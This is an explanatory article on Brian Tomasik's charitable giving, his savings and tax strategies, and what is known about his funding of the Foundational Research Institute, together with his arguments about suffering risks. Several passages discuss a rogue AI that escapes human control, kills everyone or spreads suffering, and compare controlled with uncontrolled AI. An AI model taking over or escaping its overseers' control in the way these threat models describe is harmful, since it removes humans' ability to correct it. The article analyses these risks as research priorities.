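# Brian Tomasik's personal funding of the Foundational Research Institute

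## Tomasik's donations before the institute, 2005 to 2013

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering in animals, people and minds that future technology might create. In 2006, as a student at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, Tomasik put a collection of essays online, first called Utilitarian Essays and later Essays on Reducing Suffering. Tomasik worked at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from 2009 to 2013, and in 2013 co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group on reducing future suffering. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, later ran FRI and managed its money. FRI changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020 and became a separate UK charity at the end of 2021.

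The institute grew out of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. People with these views who think about the far future worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example through advanced AI. Tomasik donated mostly to other causes before FRI existed, but the habits and savings from those years affected what Tomasik could later give the institute.

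### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Tomasik traced the idea back to a high-school club whose pizza sales each raised about $150 and took at least five to seven hours of students' time. A friend's father probably earned about $100 an hour, so Tomasik wondered why the club didn't ask him to donate an hour and a half of his pay instead.

Tomasik (2006), in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, argued that charity employees are easier to replace than donors. When a charity hires Alice for a competitive job, it turns away someone who would have done much of the same work, so she adds only what she does beyond that. Donations are harder to replace because most people give away little of their income. If somebody else had taken the corporate job, the money would probably never have reached a charity. A high earner can therefore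 fund several new charity jobs instead of filling one that already exists.

In *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*, a column for the Swarthmore student newspaper, Tomasik (2007) imagined someone who could give away $200,000 a year for 45 years. The total, $9 million, would prevent 360,000 cases of blindness at $25 each, the price claimed by the Fred Hollows Foundation, an eye-care charity. A charity worker with $30,000 a year to spare would prevent 54,000 over the same period. The comparison leaves out any good the charity worker does on the job, and Tomasik offered it only as a standard for other careers to meet. In comments added in 2014, he called the $25 figure too low to believe and was no longer sure that jobs were as replaceable as the column had suggested.

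The 2006 essay was the first explicit statement of the argument, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). The philosopher Peter Unger had already raised the idea in 1996, when he argued that academics who could earn far more in business might be obliged to do so and donate the difference. Tomasik acknowledged that many people had reached the same conclusion independently. He suggested the name "earning to give" in August 2012, when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours still called it "professional philanthropy".

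Tomasik kept revising the essay until 2019. In it, he raises an objection that fits his own case fairly well. Private-sector pay may be 3, 5 or 15 times charity pay, but the good a dollar does may vary between causes by a factor of 20, 50 or 100. Someone who does not yet know where to give may therefore gain more from a year of research than from a year of salary.

### Five years of matched gifts

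Between 2005 and 2007, Tomasik made his first donations, modest monthly sums to Vegan Outreach, a US group that promotes vegetarian and vegan eating. According to an account he published on Essays on Reducing Suffering in 2014, he began giving soon after an article by the philosopher Peter Singer persuaded him that animals could suffer. Before that, as an environmentalist, he had only encouraged his family to give to groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council.

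Tomasik's Microsoft salary and the company's matching program increased his donations. Microsoft offered each full-time US employee up to $12,000 a year in matching funds (Microsoft 2012). It matched gifts to US public charities and educational institutions dollar for dollar, and volunteering at $17 an hour. Tomasik claimed the full match through donations every year for five years.

| Year | Recipient | Tomasik's gift | With the match |
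|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Singularity Institute, for a chosen research topic | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 2010 | Vegan Outreach | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 2011 | Vegan Outreach | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 2012 | Vegan Outreach, for online advertisements | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 2013 | Animal Charity Evaluators | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | | $60,000 | $120,000 |

The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, does research on AI safety. Tomasik gave on the condition that his money support a topic more closely related to suffering than the work the institute would otherwise have done. He then began to worry that the institute might do more harm than good, and went back to donating to Vegan Outreach.

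The 2012 advertisements promoted vegetarianism. Tomasik had met Nick Cooney of The Humane League, another animal charity, and liked Cooney's attention to measuring results. Vegan Outreach agreed to spend that year's gift on the same kind of advertising. In 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (November 2012), Tomasik conservatively estimated that a dollar of such advertising prevented about 120 days of suffering on factory farms. Tomasik mainly hoped that concern for farm animals would spread to wild animals, whose suffering seemed greater by orders of magnitude.

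Tomasik's last gift of the Microsoft years went to Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares charities and recommends the best to donors. The organisation was still young, and was called Effective Animal Activism until 2013. Tomasik expected a dollar given there to achieve more than a dollar given directly to one of the recommended charities. Tomasik was also already helping to build the organisation through unpaid work, as an adviser to its founders and as a board member from 2012 to 2015.

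Tomasik might have donated much later without Microsoft's match. Tomasik gave the chance to double the money as the main reason for donating each year instead of saving it for better opportunities. Waiting can make sense when a donor's views are changing fast, as Tomasik's were. But the match doubled the money immediately, while investing it would have taken about nine years to do so at the 8 percent annual return Tomasik used in worked examples. Tomasik later compiled *Employers with Huge Matching-Donations Limits*, a list for people choosing where to work. Soros Fund Management was at the top, adding three dollars for each dollar an employee gave, on gifts of up to $100,000 a year.

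The recorded totals mostly agree with the yearly account. riceissa (2018), in *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data*, a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, put Tomasik's gifts at $36,000 to Vegan Outreach, $12,000 to Animal Charity Evaluators and $26,010 to MIRI. Three gifts of $12,000 make $36,000, which suggests that the first two totals exclude the match. The MIRI total fits less well, since it is more than twice the yearly $12,000. One gift plus Microsoft's match would explain $24,000 and leave $2,010 for some other donation, but this is a guess. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which still listed Tomasik at $26,010 in April 2026, includes matching funds in the totals of recent contributors but does not specify whether it does so for past contributors, including Tomasik.

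The 2018 figures also provide little independent confirmation, because riceissa probably drew on Tomasik's own account. They include an entry without an amount for Tomasik and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which his account also mentions as a place for family donations. Timelines Wiki provides better support for the 2013 gift. It cites the charity's own ranking of its top donors for 2012–2013, in which Tomasik shares first place with Patrick Brinich-Langlois.

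Tomasik told 80,000 Hours that the yearly gifts went to both Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, but The Humane League is not listed as a recipient in either the yearly account or the 2018 totals. He may have given it money beyond the matched amount, since he also said in the interview that he gave "a little extra" in some years.

### Shares and the donor-advised fund

The matched $12,000 was only part of what Tomasik set aside. Tomasik kept living costs low by walking to work, owning no car, eating a lot of beans and buying nearly all clothes second-hand. The money left after tax, living costs and the yearly gifts went partly into shares, as personal savings, and partly into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and pays charities later.

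Tomasik described the routine in *Assorted tips on personal finance*, on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering. Twice a month, Tomasik put part of the pay into a checking account for upcoming bills and the rest into a brokerage account, then either bought shares with the brokerage cash or moved it to the fund. Tomasik also moved shares that had risen in value over more than a year into the fund, even when already knowing which charity would get the money, because the transfer took only a few clicks.

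The reason for giving shares was tax. Suppose an investor has held some shares for over a year and they have gained $1,000. Selling them costs $150 in capital-gains tax at a rate of 15 percent. Giving them to charity costs nothing in that tax, and the gain adds $1,000 to the donor's deduction, which saves $250 for someone in the 25 percent income-tax bracket. (A donor who sold the shares and gave away all the cash would get the same deduction, so the advantage of shares over cash is the $150.)

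The fund could also be combined with the match, because Microsoft matched the fund's payment to the charity regardless of when the money had gone in. text/plain's *Microsoft Employee's Guide to Maximizing Donations* (2022) gives a later example, from after Microsoft had raised the limit to $15,000. An employee moves $30,000 of shares into the fund, deducts all of it that year, and has the fund pay out $15,000 in each of two years to collect the match twice. One year Tomasik did not have $12,000 of long-held shares and had to make up the difference with newer ones, which brought a smaller deduction.

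Gifts made this way can be hard to trace. Years may pass between the deposit, which the donor counts as a donation, and the payment to a charity. The organisation that runs the fund pools the accounts of many donors and reports the grants as its own. Tomasik did not tell 80,000 Hours how much was in the fund. In an online résumé, he put his donations since 2009 at about $200,000, far more than the total of the named gifts, and the fund may account for some of the gap.

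Tomasik later added a warning to the personal-finance page that many of its investment ideas were "naive and underinformed". He had picked individual shares more or less at random because he thought an altruist need not worry much about risk. He later considered this a mistake, since an investor with a steadier portfolio can borrow to invest more and so earn a higher return for the same risk. The warning does not cover the page's tax reasoning.

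### Leaving Microsoft

Tomasik had never expected a long career in software. The field appealed partly because its high starting pay suited a plan to earn for a few years and then "retire" to write independently. After four years at Bing, Tomasik decided that too many questions about how to do good with donations were still open, and that answering them was a full-time job. People had also repeatedly told Tomasik that the writing was good enough to be a main occupation.

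By 2012, Tomasik had partly worked out how to live without a salary. He mentioned no plan to resign in that November's interview, but he described his personal shares as a reserve for projects outside registered US charities. *Assorted tips on personal finance* states more plainly that someone who gives up a job for research can live on savings. Tomasik compared this to donating to a charity whose purpose is to have the donor do their own work.

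Tomasik could not use the donor-advised fund for that purpose. When he telephoned to ask, the fund's staff explained that account holders may give to a US public charity they founded or whose board they sit on, but may not use the money to pay themselves. Tomasik's new collaborators were in Switzerland, and the fund could not pay a foreign group directly, though a US charity might pass a grant on.

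Tomasik left Microsoft in 2013, which ended the yearly match, and reported earning too little in 2014 to owe income tax. That year Tomasik still gave small amounts to Animal Ethics, a new charity concerned partly with wild animals, and considered giving more if it ran short of money for staff. According to the 2014 account on Essays on Reducing Suffering, most of Tomasik's resources would go into "my own foundational research on reducing suffering".

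## Why Tomasik chose to support research on AI and future suffering

Tomasik decided to put most resources into research because of an argument about the far future. The future may hold far more minds than exist today, and advanced AI may determine how those minds fare. Some possible outcomes involve vast suffering, yet few people work on preventing them, and nobody knows for certain which present actions would help. Tomasik chose research over campaigning because of this uncertainty, which is also the easiest part of the argument to use against the research itself.

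### More minds, more suffering

Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that spreading into space would probably increase suffering even if people stayed in control. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off. A civilization that collected much more could run computations many orders of magnitude larger than anything biology does. Total suffering would then rise unless those computations contained almost none.

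The suffering might come from several sources. Settlers might bring wild animals to other planets, where most of the young would die painful deaths soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists or AI systems might simulate evolution or warfare in such detail that the simulated creatures felt pain. An AI might also run huge numbers of what Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines", small internal programs that work enough like the pain systems in brains to count as suffering. There may also be sources that nobody has thought of yet.

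Tomasik personally estimated a chance of about 70% that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces. The estimate counts only suffering, so a future in which colonization increased suffering could still contain far more happiness than suffering.

Colonization could also prevent suffering. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve wild animals on other planets. Tomasik answered that nobody has found such animals, that environmentalists would want to leave them alone, and that seeding a planet with life is easier than rescuing what already lives there.

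If humans stayed at home, aliens might settle the region instead and treat other minds worse than humans would. Tomasik worked through a case with invented numbers, in which colonization under humane values scores −0.5 and colonization by aliens scores −1. If there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition displaces humane values, an outcome that also scores −1, colonization from Earth has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75. Colonizing is then better than staying at home only if the chance of aliens arriving later is above 75%. Tomasik thought such a high probability was hard to defend, but acknowledged that other inputs could reverse the result.

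Tomasik doubted that later generations would stop expanding if they learned that expansion was bad, although some people argue that humanity should survive and keep its options open because they could. He thought most people who discovered an enormous new source of computing power would use it to create more minds.

Even so, Tomasik advised people who want to reduce suffering not to fight space colonization, because its supporters will probably go ahead anyway and end up with most of the power. He thought that bargaining with them to take stronger precautions against suffering as they expand offers a fair chance of partial success, instead of a tiny chance of complete success. Carl Shulman, another writer on effective altruism, had urged this view on Tomasik, who resisted it at first.

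### What AI could change

In his May 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik called AI the "brains of the operation". He thought other technologies mattered, but that AI would eventually direct them. AI could either increase or reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), writing from FRI, accordingly distinguished the suffering that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might prevent from the suffering it might cause.

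Tomasik pointed out that a rogue AI that killed everyone could still cause suffering, contrary to the popular picture, because it would need robot workers and scientific experiments, some of which might involve minds that suffer. To compare such an AI with one that follows human values, he made up estimates in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
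|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines, including robot workers | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would think crazy | −10 | |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Ways of making the physical universe larger | −100 | −70 |
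| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik did not print the totals, which make the human-inspired AI slightly worse. Yet later in the same essay he wrote that a first guess may favor the human-inspired AI, perhaps because he revised some of the numbers but not that passage. The gap is tiny compared with what he called "huge error bars", and the exercise mainly shows how little anyone knew about the answer.

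Safety research might even make things worse if it only partly succeeds. An AI with random goals has little reason to create beings like us, but one with almost the right goals might fill space with simulated people, skimp on the details to save computing power, and leave them mentally ill or terrified. If the designers keep control, they can notice the mistake and fix it. Tomasik therefore suspected that the danger is greatest when researchers can give an AI roughly human goals but cannot keep it under control.

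In an essay, Tomasik scored possible projects out of ten for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering scored 10. So did designing AI that would spread less suffering if it escaped control, for example by not colonizing space. Ordinary work on AI control scored 4. The scores were rough guesses, and Tomasik had co-founded the organisation that the essay described as the only one then focused on the design project.

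In the essay, Tomasik's median guess was that human-level AI was about 90 years away, which now looks much too long. He did not consider the matter urgent within the next few years, but he still thought early research was worthwhile, partly because it would matter most if AI arrived sooner than expected.

### Althaus and Gloor's case for the institute

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (September 2016), a paper from what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor explained why a donor might support this work. They wanted to distinguish s-risks from existential risks, which cover both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. If an event added 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, there would still be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Humanity would hardly have lost its potential, but the event would still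 count as an s-risk.

Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for all possible futures, including the terrible ones. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who requires 10 units should want humanity to survive, and someone who requires 1,000 should not, at least before considering cooperation with others. They accepted that happiness will probably exceed suffering if extreme cases of each count equally, but objected to the more optimistic estimates, such as the million to one that some effective altruists had given them in conversation.

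They also argued that many unlikely dangers can add up to a likely one. For example, ten independent dangers with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But the dangers in their essay are not fully independent, because several could occur only if software can suffer.

Their remaining points concern what a donation could achieve. A utopia requires getting nearly everything right, while avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier. Few people try to avoid them, partly because thinking about immense suffering is depressing. In the 2019 revision, Althaus and Gloor still described the institute as the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a later paper, makes a similar complaint about AI policy. This neglect suggests that a new researcher might find something important quickly, but it is not evidence that the problem can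 be solved.

### Crucial considerations and the reversals on MIRI

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that could reverse the verdict on a whole project. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, gave the example of safer seat belts. They prevent deaths, but the survivors eat meat, which harms farm animals. More driving leads to more parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals to live short and painful lives. It also leads to more climate change, which may make the world less stable. The verdict changes with each step, so stopping at any one of them and assuming that the remaining effects cancel out gives an arbitrary answer. Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik’s Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, identifies the rejection of this shortcut as one of the essay's main claims.

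Tomasik also described a boy, Andrew, who keeps changing his mind about donating blood. His dislike of needles counts as −1. He then learns that blood saves lives (+3), becomes an environmentalist (−5), starts caring about the animals that people harm (−2), decides that human activity spares wild animals from suffering by reducing their numbers (+10), and notices that donating takes time (−1). The running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4. The five later discoveries average +1, with a standard error of 2.6, so they are almost no help in predicting whether the next one will be positive. Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, objected that real discoveries may change a person's entire value system and affect one another, which makes them very hard to model as separate draws.

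Tomasik went through similar reversals over MIRI. When making the earmarked 2009 gift, Tomasik thought the institute's work was plausibly beneficial, despite its limited attention to animals and suffering. In 2010, Tomasik began to worry that preventing extinction might allow more suffering later, and was unsure whether an AI with humane goals would cause less suffering than a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can into paperclips.

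By 2014 Tomasik again endorsed donations to MIRI, this time for the sake of compromise, because research on making AI friendly might benefit people with many different values. Of the catastrophic risks, AI also seemed to be the one on which people who want less suffering and people who want more happiness were most likely to agree.

The second doubt of 2010 remained. Tomasik still listed the comparison with the paperclip maximizer as unclear, but had come to think that another consideration mattered more. That consideration was also uncertain. The most ambitious form of compromise is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Tomasik thought it unlikely even if people kept control of AI, and rated promoting it only 2 out of 10. His endorsement therefore depended on cruder compromises being possible.

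### What better information is worth

Someone in this position might pay for research first because learning whether a project is good can be worth more than the project. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 45% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. Acting without knowing which yields 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 units of good on average. Learning the answer first, and acting only if the project is good, yields 0.55. The information therefore adds 0.45, more than four times the project's expected value without it.

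That result assumes that the research is free, arrives in time and is always right. If it instead gives the right answer with probability q, whether the project is good or bad, then acting only when the answer is favorable yields 0.55q − 0.45(1 − q), or q − 0.45. This is 0.25 if the research is right 70% of the time, 0.15 at 60%, and 0.10 at 55%, which is the same as the donor would get by acting without the research.

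Even a small improvement could be valuable if many donors used it. At 60% accuracy the gain is 0.05 per project, or one full unit over 20 projects of the same size. But research on the far future may not be even 60% accurate, and there is no obvious way to check. Tomasik thought about MIRI for years, reversed the verdict twice and left a central question open. Tomasik expected it to take 5 to 10 years just to decide whether human-controlled AI was desirable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes such research as recent and says that it may yet identify other likely causes.

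### How much better can one charity be?

Tomasik rejected the kind of reasoning that might lead a reader of the s-risk essays to conclude that a dollar for FRI does trillions of times more good than a dollar for an ordinary charity. In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* (2014), he guessed that many charities differ in expected cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and those within one field by less than about 5 times. Some charities do harm on a similar scale.

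Comparing charities only on their main goals can overstate the difference between them, because they also have other effects. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 on its main goal and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times better overall, compared with 1,000 times on the main goal alone. An outstanding charity can also usually attract other donors, which makes any one gift less important.

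The usual counterexample comes from eye care. According to *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), training a guide dog costs about $50,000, enough for a thousand operations to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. However, this comparison leaves out side effects, which Tomasik's claim included.

The two positions are mostly consistent. The case for FRI requires only a good chance that its research does several times as much good as the alternatives, not an astronomical multiplier. Tomasik also made an exception for charities with unusual values, because most donors will not fill their funding gaps and a good opportunity can last for years. By contrast, he expected money from larger funders to reduce the value of early gifts to ordinary AI safety, and wrote in 2017 that the field's growth had largely matched this forecast.

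But accepting both positions means giving up the most dramatic argument for donating, which simply multiplies the value of a gift to FRI by the number of future minds. That argument fails because other charities also affect the future. Tomasik thought that studying future suffering was probably many times more important than studying dung beetles, but would still choose 1,000 papers on each over 1,001 papers on future suffering and none on dung beetles, because methods and insights spread between fields.

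In his essay on AI, Tomasik favored working mainly on questions specific to suffering, while directing donations and other resources to AI safety when good opportunities arose. Someone who followed this plan might do a lot of work for FRI but give it little money.

### Objections

In July 2017 Mike Johnson published *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, the post opposed the institute's "Type-A materialism", which is roughly the view that once science has explained everything a brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. On this view, no hidden fact settles whether a borderline system suffers, so people have to decide what to count as suffering. Johnson worried that this leaves suffering too ill-defined to reduce.

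Tomasik's own writing partly supports this worry. In the essay on astronomical suffering, Tomasik saw perhaps a 10% chance of coming to believe, after enough reflection, that large parts of the physical universe contain suffering. That belief would change almost every estimate. One reply is that a concept can be useful even if its boundaries are unclear. A person can oppose detailed simulations of animals being eaten alive without knowing whether an atom can suffer. This reply works less well for suffering subroutines, which are the sort of borderline case that FRI's comparisons depend on.

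Michael Dickens, a donor who compared charities at length in 2015, considered FRI and Animal Ethics but made neither a finalist. The finalists were MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators and Raising for Effective Giving, which raised money for the other two. Dickens's general standards may explain why FRI was not among them. Dickens valued happiness as well as the absence of suffering, and judged human survival to be good in expectation. Dickens also wanted signs that a far-future charity was effective, such as success at short-term goals, and FRI was only two years old. Dickens did come close to the institute's thinking in suggesting that research on cooperation between agents with different goals might be more valuable than research on giving AI human values, because it seemed less likely to produce a terrible future for animals.

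Many philosophers reject suffering-focused ethics. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, so they think enough happiness can outweigh any agony. If preventing suffering takes absolute priority, an empty universe is better than a flourishing one in which somebody has a headache. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) defends suffering-focused views, including the claim that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so also creates suffering. Others think such large numbers of good and bad experiences are too difficult to weigh with confidence. Althaus and Gloor replied that people who are unsure which moral view is right should still give some resources to preventing s-risks. That argument supports some funding for the work, but it does not show that a donor who weighs happiness and suffering equally should put FRI first.

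Finally, the research might do harm. Work that makes AI safety partly successful could increase the risk of the near misses Tomasik described. Hostile campaigning against space colonization could give people who want to reduce suffering a bad name, which is one reason Tomasik insisted on cooperation. In a 2022 note reproduced in Grilo's *Brian Tomasik on charity* (2024), Tomasik still recommended research on s-risks as the best way to reduce expected suffering in the long run, but wrote that it was hard to know whether one's impact was "even net good on balance".

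## Who paid for the institute, 2013 to 2019

FRI had no money in its first months. According to Timelines, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. Its web domain dates from 30 August, and Tomasik stayed at Microsoft until October. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page reports no expenses for 2013, because volunteers did all the work.

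The work began to cost money in 2014, and most of the money probably came from private donors to the Swiss charities associated with FRI. Those charities published their accounts but not their donors' names, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was Tomasik's.

### The accounts

| Year | What FRI spent | Who handled the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Nothing | Nobody |
| 2014 | $28,422 | Probably GBS Switzerland, for the most part |
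| 2015 | CHF 72,261 | GBS Switzerland (CHF 64,039) and EACH (CHF 8,222) |
| 2016 | CHF 245,154 | EAF |
| 2017 | CLR gives no separate figure | EAF |
| 2018 | Part of "EAF core" | EAF |
| 2019 | Part of EAF's planned budget of $925,000 | EAF |

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reports that the two associations that preceded it, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), spent CHF 29,204 on "Research" in 2014. GBS Switzerland carried out this research with FRI, and all but CHF 308 of the money went through GBS Switzerland. The total is so close to FRI's $28,422 that the two figures probably describe much the same costs, and adding them would count the money twice. They may not overlap completely, because the Swiss figure also covers a blog called Crucial Considerations, which EAF describes as a GBS Switzerland project but Timelines lists as one of FRI's.

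In 2015, FRI received 18% of the CHF 391,271 that the group spent on its own projects. Its share of the group's total expenses was lower, at 6.5%, because 65% of those expenses were grants to other organisations.

Two organizations paid the staff because EACH could offer donors a tax deduction slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland could. Some large early gifts therefore went to EACH, which then hired some of the staff. The arrangement ended in late 2015, when GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF and EACH dissolved.

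FRI's costs more than tripled in 2016, and its income grew even faster. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* for FRI shows donations of CHF 565,148. Salaries cost CHF 105,020, travel and accommodation CHF 55,675, outside contractors CHF 33,002, and rent CHF 5,760. FRI ended the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703, enough for another 15 months at the same rate of spending.

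For 2017, the Center on Long-Term Risk refers readers to the reports of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF as a whole shrank that year from about 25 full-time posts to 18.5, and half of the reduction came from turning its animal-advocacy project into separate organisations. EAF admitted in its *Annual Review 2017* that in July it had overestimated its funds and planned too optimistically as a result. It blamed the complexity of its finances, which involved four currencies, tax exemption in five countries and large sums it was passing on to other charities.

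### How EAF divided its income in 2016

Besides FRI, EAF ran three other projects in 2016: Sentience Politics, which campaigned for animals; Raising for Effective Giving, which collected donations for other charities, largely from poker players; and Outreach, which promoted effective altruism. Some donors made restricted donations, which EAF could spend only on the project the donor named. Others left the choice to EAF, which divided the money as follows, in Swiss francs.

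| Project | Unrestricted gifts | Restricted gifts | Other income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 438,622 | 52,394 | 75,563 | 566,579 |
| Outreach | 279,592 | 50,672 | 49,906 | 380,170 |
| Sentience Politics | 90,630 | 134,687 | 31,560 | 256,877 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 69,073 | 134,621 | 31,244 | 234,938 |

FRI received half of the unrestricted gifts but only 14% of the restricted ones. Most of its income therefore came from people who had given to EAF in general, and it depended on EAF's board deciding that the research deserved the money. Donors may have had more influence than the table shows, because EAF considered their interests and preferences as well as each project's effectiveness and need for more funding. Someone who cared mainly about FRI could have told EAF so without restricting the gift.

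Lukas Gloor, the board's president, and David Althaus, who joined the board in 2016, published FRI's paper on s-risks that year. Board members were unpaid, but these two helped decide how much money went to their own field.

FRI's statement lists no restricted donations, while EAF's breakdown lists CHF 52,394, but both add up to CHF 566,579. In FRI's statement, that total consists of CHF 565,148 in donations, CHF 1,430 in extraordinary income and CHF 1 in interest. The restricted amounts probably differ because a gift reserved for FRI is no longer restricted once FRI has it, since FRI can spend it on any of its work. The statement comes from a copy on an unofficial website, and the matching total is some evidence that the copy is accurate.

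About CHF 74,000 that EAF called "other income" appears as donations in FRI's statement. EAF said this category included exchange-rate differences but did not itemise the rest.

If Tomasik gave EAF money in 2016 on condition that it went to FRI, he probably gave no more than CHF 52,394, the total from all donors who set that condition. An unrestricted gift could have been larger.

### Tomasik's fundraising and unpaid work

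In a résumé, Tomasik reports that he "fundraised the entire 2015 budget" and hired FRI's first full-time employee. FRI spent CHF 72,261 that year, which gives a rough idea of the sum involved, though its budget may have differed from its spending.

The résumé does not name the donors. Tomasik may have persuaded people to give to GBS Switzerland and EACH, which then paid FRI's bills. Some of the money could have been Tomasik's own, but "fundraised" would be an odd word for that, and the résumé lists personal donations in a separate section that does not mention FRI.

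Tomasik also worked in 2015 as a software engineer at FlyHomes, a property company. The salary could have funded a gift to FRI, or covered living costs while Tomasik worked for the institute without pay.

There is no sign that FRI ever paid Tomasik. Grilo reproduced a summary from a page that Tomasik first published in 2014 and last revised substantially in May 2018. In it, Tomasik described FRI as an organisation "that I co-founded and volunteer for". Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) gives Tomasik's title as Research Lead, but this is weak evidence of a salaried post because volunteers had run the whole institute at first. FRI's 2016 statement does not show whether Tomasik was paid, because it gives totals for salaries and contractors without naming anyone.

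Tomasik's unpaid work may have been worth more to FRI than any donation. EAF's 2019 budget comes to about $77,000 per full-time post, including overheads. At that rate, two years of full-time volunteering would be worth $154,000, more than five times what FRI spent in 2014. This comparison is crude because Tomasik's hours are unknown, and some of them went into Essays on Reducing Suffering and his job at FlyHomes. FRI might also have chosen less research if it had needed to pay for it.

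Tomasik bore part of this cost by giving up a Microsoft salary. This was a form of personal funding, but it would not appear in the institute's accounts as a donation.

### How much money could Tomasik have given?

Tomasik has donated about $200,000 since 2009, according to his résumé. The list that riceissa published in July 2018 includes recipients for $74,010 of this, none of it to FRI. Any gifts to FRI therefore total at most roughly $126,000.

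FRI spent about $346,000 up to the end of 2016, counting one franc as one dollar, which is close enough for those years. The full $126,000 would have covered 36% of this. But FRI spent only about $101,000 up to the end of 2015, so Tomasik could in principle have paid for everything until then.

Tomasik's plans make a large gift to FRI unlikely. *My Donations Past and Present*, a page on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, describes FRI in 2014 as the place where Tomasik worked. The only current gifts it mentions went to Animal Ethics, and Tomasik planned to put most of his resources into research. The page would have been an obvious place to mention any plan for a large gift to FRI.

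The donor-advised fund was also poorly suited to supporting FRI in its early years, because it could not pay a Swiss group directly. Personal savings outside the fund did not have this restriction. EAF offered tax-exempt giving in the United States by 2017, and its American arm, the Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc., has published accounts from 2018 onward.

There are several reasons not to treat the $126,000 as an estimate of what FRI received:

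- The $200,000 is a round number without a date. Parts of the résumé date from 2015, while others mention the name that FRI adopted in 2020. The Wikipedia article *Brian Tomasik* gives a total of more than $200,000 as of 2019, citing a news article from January of that year.
- Microsoft's matching money may be in one total but not the other. If the $200,000 includes the match, the five yearly gifts account for $120,000 of it and leave only $80,000. If the $26,010 listed for MIRI includes a $12,000 match but the $200,000 does not, the remainder rises to about $138,000.
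- The list is incomplete. It leaves out the small gifts to Animal Ethics, for example.
- Some of the $200,000 may still have been in the donor-advised fund.

FRI's absence from the list is only weak evidence that Tomasik gave it nothing. The list includes gifts to EAF, such as $8,580.58 from Alfredo Parra, who later became EAF's vice-president. A gift from Tomasik to EAF could have appeared too, but probably only if someone had made it public.

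No published source documents a cash gift from Tomasik to FRI. A modest gift would be easy to miss, especially if Tomasik made it through one of the Swiss charities. A gift large enough to pay for most of the early work is harder to reconcile with Tomasik's statement that the 2015 money came from fundraising.

### Grants and the 2018 appeal

One early institutional grant went to a researcher connected with FRI. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, announced its first AI safety grants. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) named 37 winning teams from almost 300 proposals and promised them about $7 million over three years. The money came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page later listed a total of $6.5 million.

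Kaj Sotala, whom Timelines lists as an FRI researcher at the time, received $20,000, the smallest grant of the round but more than a quarter of what FRI spent in 2015. The grant should not count as FRI income without better evidence, because a grant to a researcher does not necessarily pass through their institute's accounts, and FRI's 2016 statement mentions only private donors as a source of EAF's funding.

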